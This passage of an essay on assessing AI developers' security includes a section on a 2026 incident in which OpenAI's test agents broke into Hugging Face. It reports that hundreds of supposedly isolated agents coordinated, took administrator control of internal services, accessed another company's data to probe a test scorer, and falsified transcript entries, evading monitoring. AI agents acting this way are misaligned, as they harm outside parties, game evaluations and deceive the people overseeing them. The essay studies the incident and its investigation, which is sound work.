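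Marsh McLennan (2023) had earlier found a far larger difference. Organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that did not. The settings may not have caused the whole difference, since organisations with this kind of automation may also have larger security teams. Another weakness of questionnaires is that insurance applicants have reasons to overstate their controls. They know that their answers affect the price, and Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* notes that some controls had become a minimum requirement for getting cover at all.

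The broker Marsh McLennan has also compared Bitsight's external ratings with its own loss data, in a study described in Bitsight's *These 14 cybersecurity analytics can help you make better cyber insurance decisions*. CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, advertises a "Combined Score" that correlated with claims in another Marsh McLennan study, of about 3,700 policies. The name alone does not show that the score includes internal records.

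None of these results answers the main question of whether internal controls and external scans together predict losses better than either alone. A suitable study would build three models for the same companies, one using scans, one using verified internal records and one using both, and test how well each predicts later losses. One obstacle is that insurers keep application forms and claims in separate systems that don't exchange data, according to RAND researcher Romanosky in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers*.

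For now, the case for combining the two kinds of evidence about AI developers rests on logic and on individual incidents.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies at first investigated separately, and each had records that the other lacked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The company could reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. But it did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download. Someone assessing OpenAI that day who read the disclosure would have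 had no reason to connect the intrusion with OpenAI.

Hugging Face later recovered logs from an outside workspace that the agents had used and matched them with its own. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company found that the agents had accessed customer content in five datasets.

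OpenAI's August technical report describes how its investigation became linked to Hugging Face's. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research network, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

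The matching credentials were not conclusive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where other attackers could have found them too. OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two incidents might be the same. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely. All three matches together would have a very high likelihood ratio, because it is hard to think of a reason other than a single incident for them to appear in both companies' records.

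OpenAI's records then showed which models were involved: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work. They also showed that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline and added restrictions, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An assessor with these records could see that the monitoring had detected serious problems before the intrusion, and that the response had failed to prevent it.

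Some published accounts of the incident share OpenAI as a source. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) bases its timeline on a presentation that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Hugging Face's later reconstruction also refers to OpenAI's account for the steps on other companies' systems. Where these accounts agree with OpenAI's report because they use OpenAI's information, the accounts and the report should count as one piece of evidence, as should an audit and a test that agree because they used the same system list.

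OpenAI also let outsiders examine some of its internal records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe spending six days at OpenAI over three visits, where they spoke in depth with nine of its researchers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

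OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search. To check how much was still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' shared message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The second set was a much better basis for a conclusion than the first, which could have left out agents that behaved differently.

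Their evidence also explained why the agents had attacked. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents took, but would have been poor evidence of this motive.

The agreed scope excluded most of the questions a security assessor would ask, including how far the intrusion went, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the review to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed start as 26 June, but add that nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators' account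 is the better guide to the formal scope, though Fortune's dates are close to the period they examined in practice.

| Claim | Evidence from Hugging Face | Evidence from OpenAI | Could METR and Redwood check it? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion | Server name, storage account, replaced credentials | Matching credentials and agent transcripts | Yes, from the transcripts | Very strong |
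| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Little | Transcripts and messages | Yes | Good, with doubts about the analysis |
| The agents accessed customer content in only five datasets | Its own logs and the recovered workspace logs | Transcripts might help | Outside the scope | Mostly Hugging Face's own account |
| The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data | None | OpenAI's statement | Outside the scope | Mostly OpenAI's word |
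| OpenAI's repairs will prevent a similar incident | None | A published plan | Outside the scope | Weak until somebody tests them |

The investigators could not be certain that the records were intact, even within their scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly, but could not rule it out. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones might not have been visible in a transcript.

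The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they analysed it with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Another company's model would have been a more independent check, but sending it OpenAI's confidential transcripts would have created a security risk.

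The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. They also acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators had affected some decisions about drafting and removals, though they stood by their conclusions.

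OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, according to its incident notice (OpenAI, 2026). This could cover some of what METR and Redwood's scope left out. But a statement by OpenAI that CrowdStrike validated its findings is weaker evidence than a report from CrowdStrike on what it examined and where it disagreed.

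A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents if companies refused. Wijk and colleagues were more positive about OpenAI's cooperation, which had improved their data considerably between visits. METR has called for wider investigations that would trace misbehaviour to a model's training and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expects such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

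## How should a partial assessment state its uncertainty?

The METR and Redwood investigators stated what their review of the Hugging Face incident had left out, so readers can decide how far to rely on each finding. A customer who receives only a "B" for a whole company cannot do this, because the grade does not show which controls the assessor checked.

### What a usable statement contains

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The report should also list what the auditor left out and why, for example because time ran out or the company denied access.

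A security statement needs to name the attacker. RAND (2024), in a summary of its report on model weights, estimates that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. "The weights are probably safe" could therefore be true if the attacker is an amateur but false if it is a state.

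The table shows what a statement might contain for the invented developer whose audit and red-team test relied on the same system list.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The attacker would probably fail to copy a full set of the weights |
| Attacker | A crime syndicate with ten professionals, several months and $1 million |
| Scope | The 40 storage systems on the developer's list, but not customer data or research methods |
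| Date and expiry | Evidence from January to June; valid until December, or until the developer changes cloud provider |
| Kinds of evidence | External scan, audit of approvals and storage logs, one red-team campaign |
| Not examined | Any copy missing from the list, because the auditor had no time to search for one |
| What would change the conclusion | A copy made without approval, a successful attack, or a store missing from the list |

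Precise claims are easier to correct when new facts emerge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a safety report that corrected an earlier one, which had given a risk rating of "very low". If a rating lists working filters as a condition, readers know to discard it once they learn the filters were off.

The later report also describes contractors at data-labelling suppliers who exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, and had access for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. An assessor who had concluded that contractors could use only the models they needed for their work would have to withdraw that claim, but could keep a separate claim that nobody had copied the weights, because Anthropic reported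 no theft of weights.

Most readers will see only a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board receive the full report and that the company publish a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair. The summary should keep the list of what the auditor didn't examine, since the company has a reason to cut it.

### Passed, failed, not examined, not applicable

Each control in an assessment should carry one of four labels. "Passed" means the assessor checked the control and it met the criteria, and "failed" means the assessor checked it and it did not meet them. "Not examined" means the assessor has no result. "Not applicable" means the control would serve no purpose at this company, as with a limit on copying the weights of a model that anyone may download.

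Suppose an assessment covers ten security controls. Four pass, one fails, four go unexamined and one does not apply. Of the five controls with a result, 80% passed. But nine controls apply, so the share that works could be anywhere from 44% (four of nine) to 89% (eight of nine). The 2026 Cybernews ranking in effect used the low end of such a range, because it gave companies no credit for security measures they kept private.

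A label should also specify what the assessor checked. An assessor might pass an approval rule on its design without examining whether it works in practice. "Not examined" needs a reason, so that readers can tell whether the company refused to show its logs or the auditor ran out of time. "Not applicable" also needs a reason, because a company could otherwise use it to exclude awkward controls from the count.

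A partial assessment should list known gaps separately from areas it did not examine. For example, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to a security researcher's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report (rud.is, 2026). If the criteria require monitoring of everyone, the control fails for the people and machines it leaves out.

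The most dangerous mistake is to record "passed" for something nobody has checked. The Washington Times (2024) reported a third-hand example from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that had studied security at AI labs. A lab's security official was reportedly unconcerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. But a state would probably keep a stolen model private, so the official had almost no evidence either way.

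### Likelihood and confidence

A partial assessment needs to state both the likelihood that a claim is true and the assessor's confidence in the evidence behind it. Two assessors might both put the likelihood at 85%, one after six months of reading logs and the other after an afternoon with the company's published policies. A single new document could change the second assessor's estimate much more easily.

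American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns a numerical range to each of seven likelihood terms. Analysts also explain how good their sources are and may state a level of confidence. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because readers could take "high confidence" to mean "very likely", although an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

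The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes a similar distinction in its 2010 guidance to the scientists who write its reports. They rate confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. They express likelihood as a probability on a separate scale. The IPCC uses some of the same likelihood terms as ICD 203 but assigns them different probabilities.

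| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

A probability of 85% is "very likely" under ICD 203 but only "likely" under the IPCC's scale, so an assessor should give the number as well as the word. For the invented developer, the assessor could write that a crime syndicate would very likely (85%) fail to copy the weights on the listed systems. In the next sentence, the assessor could state moderate confidence, because the audit and the red-team test used the same system list.

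Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a partial model for stating uncertainty. It deals mainly with whether the company's AI models might pursue unintended aims, and it divides its argument into numbered claims with terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". It has separate sections for limitations and out-of-scope matters. One of its claims is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, so readers can challenge the list of threats as well as the conclusion about each one. However, "somewhat likely" is in neither of the two official scales, so anyone who uses it has to define it.

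According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what models could do. A security assessor could likewise report lower confidence if, for example, a developer replaced its storage logs with a system the assessor did not fully understand.

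### When an auditor cannot give a clean opinion

Financial auditors have long had rules for reporting on incomplete evidence. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version of an international standard, an auditor must modify the opinion if the evidence shows that the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers. The auditor must also modify it if they cannot get enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are free of such errors.

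The Australian standard-setter AUASB lists three kinds of modified opinion: qualified, adverse and disclaimer. The choice depends on whether the auditor found errors or lacked evidence, and on whether the problem is "pervasive", which roughly means it affects the accounts as a whole. The table follows the summary in *Auditors’ Reports*, a set of university lecture slides, and adds invented security examples.

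| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | The accounts follow the accounting rules | Every full copy of the weights had two approvals |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, but it is not pervasive | The rule worked, except that staff at a small test site broke it |
| Adverse | Errors are material and pervasive | Staff at most sites copied weights without approval |
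| Disclaimer | Missing evidence is material and pervasive | The developer withheld the storage logs for every site |

A refusal of access leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and the auditor should explain the reasons in the report. *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, applies this rule whether the client imposes the restriction or circumstances such as bad timing or poor records cause it. A restriction alone does not justify an adverse opinion, which requires evidence that the control failed.

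The choice between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer depends on the size of the gap. A qualified opinion uses the words "except for", according to the standard quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (2020), an American body for the audit profession. This works well when a company's accounts are sound apart from one warehouse that the auditor could not visit, since the warehouse holds only part of the stock. But one unexamined copy of the weights may be as useful to a thief as all the others together. An auditor who could not examine a copy should probably disclaim an opinion on whether the weights are protected and give clean opinions on narrower claims, such as whether staff at the main site followed the approval rule.

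Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. They cite the international and American standards in support, but an adverse inference, which is a judgement about what the missing records would probably show, is different from an adverse opinion. Whether the inference is justified depends on how often well-protected and poorly protected developers refuse. Suppose a developer initially has a 50% chance of being well protected. If 10% of well-protected developers and 30% of poorly protected ones refused, a refusal would lower that chance to 25%. If both groups refused equally often, it would stay at 50%.

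A developer can have good reasons to keep its defences from the public, but it has weaker reasons to keep them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works on the developer's own computers. The auditor can therefore fairly count an unexplained refusal of access against the company, as long as they report it separately from the test results. Brundage and colleagues also want an independent arbitrator for disputes over access, which would help when a company claims that the auditor's request is a security risk.

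Financial standards don't cover every question about security. Accountants have thresholds for what counts as material, but there is no agreed threshold for how much an AI developer's systems can change before an auditor should look at them again. Until there is one, the auditor and the developer should decide before the audit which gaps would rule out a clean opinion.

### Putting bounds on the missing part

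The 85% for the invented developer applies to the copies on its list. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that another full copy exists, perhaps on a researcher's old server, and nobody knows how well the developer protects it. A copy counts as protected here if a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal it. If *q* is the unknown probability that the extra copy is protected, and its protection is independent of the others', then:

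Probability that all copies are protected = 0.85 × (0.80 + 0.20 × *q*)

The result ranges from 68% in the worst case, where *q* is 0, to 85% in the best case, where *q* is 1. The assessor should therefore report that the probability is between about 68% and 85%.

Independence may be a poor assumption, because a developer that loses track of copies may also be careless with the ones it knows about. Without the assumption, the lower bound falls to 65%. The probability that an unprotected extra copy exists is at most 20%, so this possibility can lower the original 85% by at most 20 percentage points.

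The 20% is also a judgement, so the assessor should show how the result changes with other values.

| Chance that an unexamined copy exists | Probability that all copies are protected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% to 85% |
| 20% | 68% to 85% |
| 40% | 51% to 85% |
| 100% | 0% to 85% |

In the last row, the auditor has found the extra copy but hasn't yet examined it. The range is much wider than before because the auditor now knows that the gap is real, even though the developer's security hasn't changed. If the auditor then examined the copy and found a 90% chance that it was protected, the range would shrink to a single figure of about 77%.

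The auditor could narrow the range by searching cloud bills and storage inventories. This could reduce the chance of an unknown copy from 20% to 5% and raise the lower bound from 68% to 81%. Collecting more of the same evidence, such as another thousand approval records for the listed systems, would not narrow the range because those records don't cover the old server.

An assessment made entirely from outside would have far wider bounds. Suppose a thief could reach the weights by any of five routes. The assessor is 93% sure that each of two unrelated routes is closed but knows nothing about the other three. The probability that all five are closed is then somewhere between 0% and 86%.

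### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Whether a range is narrow enough for a manager to accept or reject a supplier depends on the company's requirement. With a range of 68% to 85%, the supplier passes if the company requires at least a 60% chance of adequate protection, and fails if it requires 90%, whatever the missing evidence would show. Even a range of 0% to 86% would be enough to reject the supplier at 90%. If the requirement falls inside the range, such as 75%, the decision stays open, and the manager knows to ask about copies missing from the list.

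Insurers have a stronger version of the complaint because they need one number to set a price. They could use the middle of the range, about 77%, but that assumes the extra copy has an even chance of being protected, and nobody has evidence for that. An insurer can still make this assumption as a business decision and charge more for the uncertainty, but the assessor should not present it as a finding. For an irreversible loss, such as the theft of weights by a hostile state, the lower end of the range is a more sensible guide.

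The range can also mislead if a company advertises only its upper end. "Up to 85%" would be accurate but leave out the reason for the uncertainty. An assessor can reduce this risk by putting the lower figure first and requiring the company to quote both.

When the evidence is too limited, the assessor should withhold the overall grade. One workable rule is to give a grade only if the whole range falls within a single band. If a B covers 60% to 90%, the invented developer gets a B even in the worst case. If a B starts at 75%, the missing copy could move the developer into a lower band, so the assessor should leave the grade blank. In the experiment by Hanad and colleagues, predicted scores became unstable when fewer checks applied, which supports similar caution when there are few checks.

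If an assessor withholds grades, a company that expects a bad result could refuse access and receive a blank, which may look better than a D. Customers might then choose a supplier by its reputation or advertising. The assessor can limit both problems by publishing the reason for the blank, every failure found, and grades for the narrower claims that the evidence supports. For example, the assessor might give a developer a B for its public servers, report that its contractor accounts failed a test, and leave the protection of its weights ungraded.

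### The reported SL3 ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Reuters' account of the report, carried by Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

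Gupta quotes two former American officials on the record in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' security practices, said that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that they could do much more and that the government should require it. Her quoted remarks don't include a rating.

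Neither Daily Sabah nor Gupta identifies the assessors, the systems they examined, their methods or the dates of their work. It is also unclear whether Rosen reached her view independently or relied on the same assessments. If she did rely on them, her statement adds little to what the two unnamed people said. The news accounts that repeat the ratings all draw on the Financial Times, so they count as one piece of evidence.

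The companies' answers did not settle the matter. The Greek news site Protothema reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state attackers required more investment and cooperation with the government. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *חשש בארה"ב* that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened limits on the computers it uses for development. No company disputes the ratings in the replies quoted in these accounts.

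Small differences in wording affect what the ratings mean. Daily Sabah and Protothema place the companies at or slightly below level three, while Gupta writes "at or below Level 3", which taken literally could include SL1. RAND defined no half-levels, so a company just below SL3 is at SL2, perhaps with many of the SL3 measures in place. Gupta's statement that the companies' protections can deter cybercriminals would follow from a rating of SL3, but not from a rating just below it.

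| Claim | Support from the report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors placed both companies near SL3 | Fair | Two unnamed people described the ratings, and Rosen gave a similar view |
| Neither company can reliably stop a capable state | Fair for OpenAI, stronger for Anthropic | Anthropic admitted in August that its own protections were insufficient |
| Both companies can stop a crime syndicate | Weak | A company just below SL3 may fall short |
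| One company protects its weights better than the other | None | The accounts describe both in the same terms |
| Chinese hackers have stolen the weights | None | ynet notes that the report contains no evidence of theft |
| Customers' uploaded files are poorly protected | None | RAND's scale covers model weights only |

An assessor using ICD 203 might judge it very likely that neither company had reached SL4 when the assessments took place. In a separate sentence, the assessor would state moderate confidence in that judgement for Anthropic, because of its own admission, and low confidence for OpenAI, where the evidence comes mainly from unnamed people and Rosen. The assessor could not set an expiry date without knowing when the assessments took place. If Anthropic moved staff to security work afterwards, its rating may already be out of date.

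An auditor with only these news accounts would have to disclaim an opinion on whether either company meets SL3. The assessors may have excellent evidence, but readers cannot check how they interpreted RAND's levels or whether they examined every copy of the weights.

A good grade from an outside scan would not contradict the reported ratings. The scan cannot detect the measures that distinguish SL3 from SL4, so the grade could hardly help anyone decide between those levels. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of developers at SL3 and 65% of those at SL4 receive an A for their public systems. An A would then be only about 1.08 times as probable at SL4.

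A bad outside grade, such as the D that Cybernews gave OpenAI in 2025, would not contradict the ratings either, but it would do little to confirm them, because faults on a public website are weak evidence about how well a company protects its model weights.

Challenging the reported ratings would require evidence about the weights themselves. The ratings could be too low if a named auditor confirmed that hardware limits the flow of data from every weight store, as RAND recommends at SL4, and that a well-funded team with inside knowledge had failed to get past it. If the auditor found a copy of the weights on an employee's laptop, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above, even "just below SL3" would be too high.
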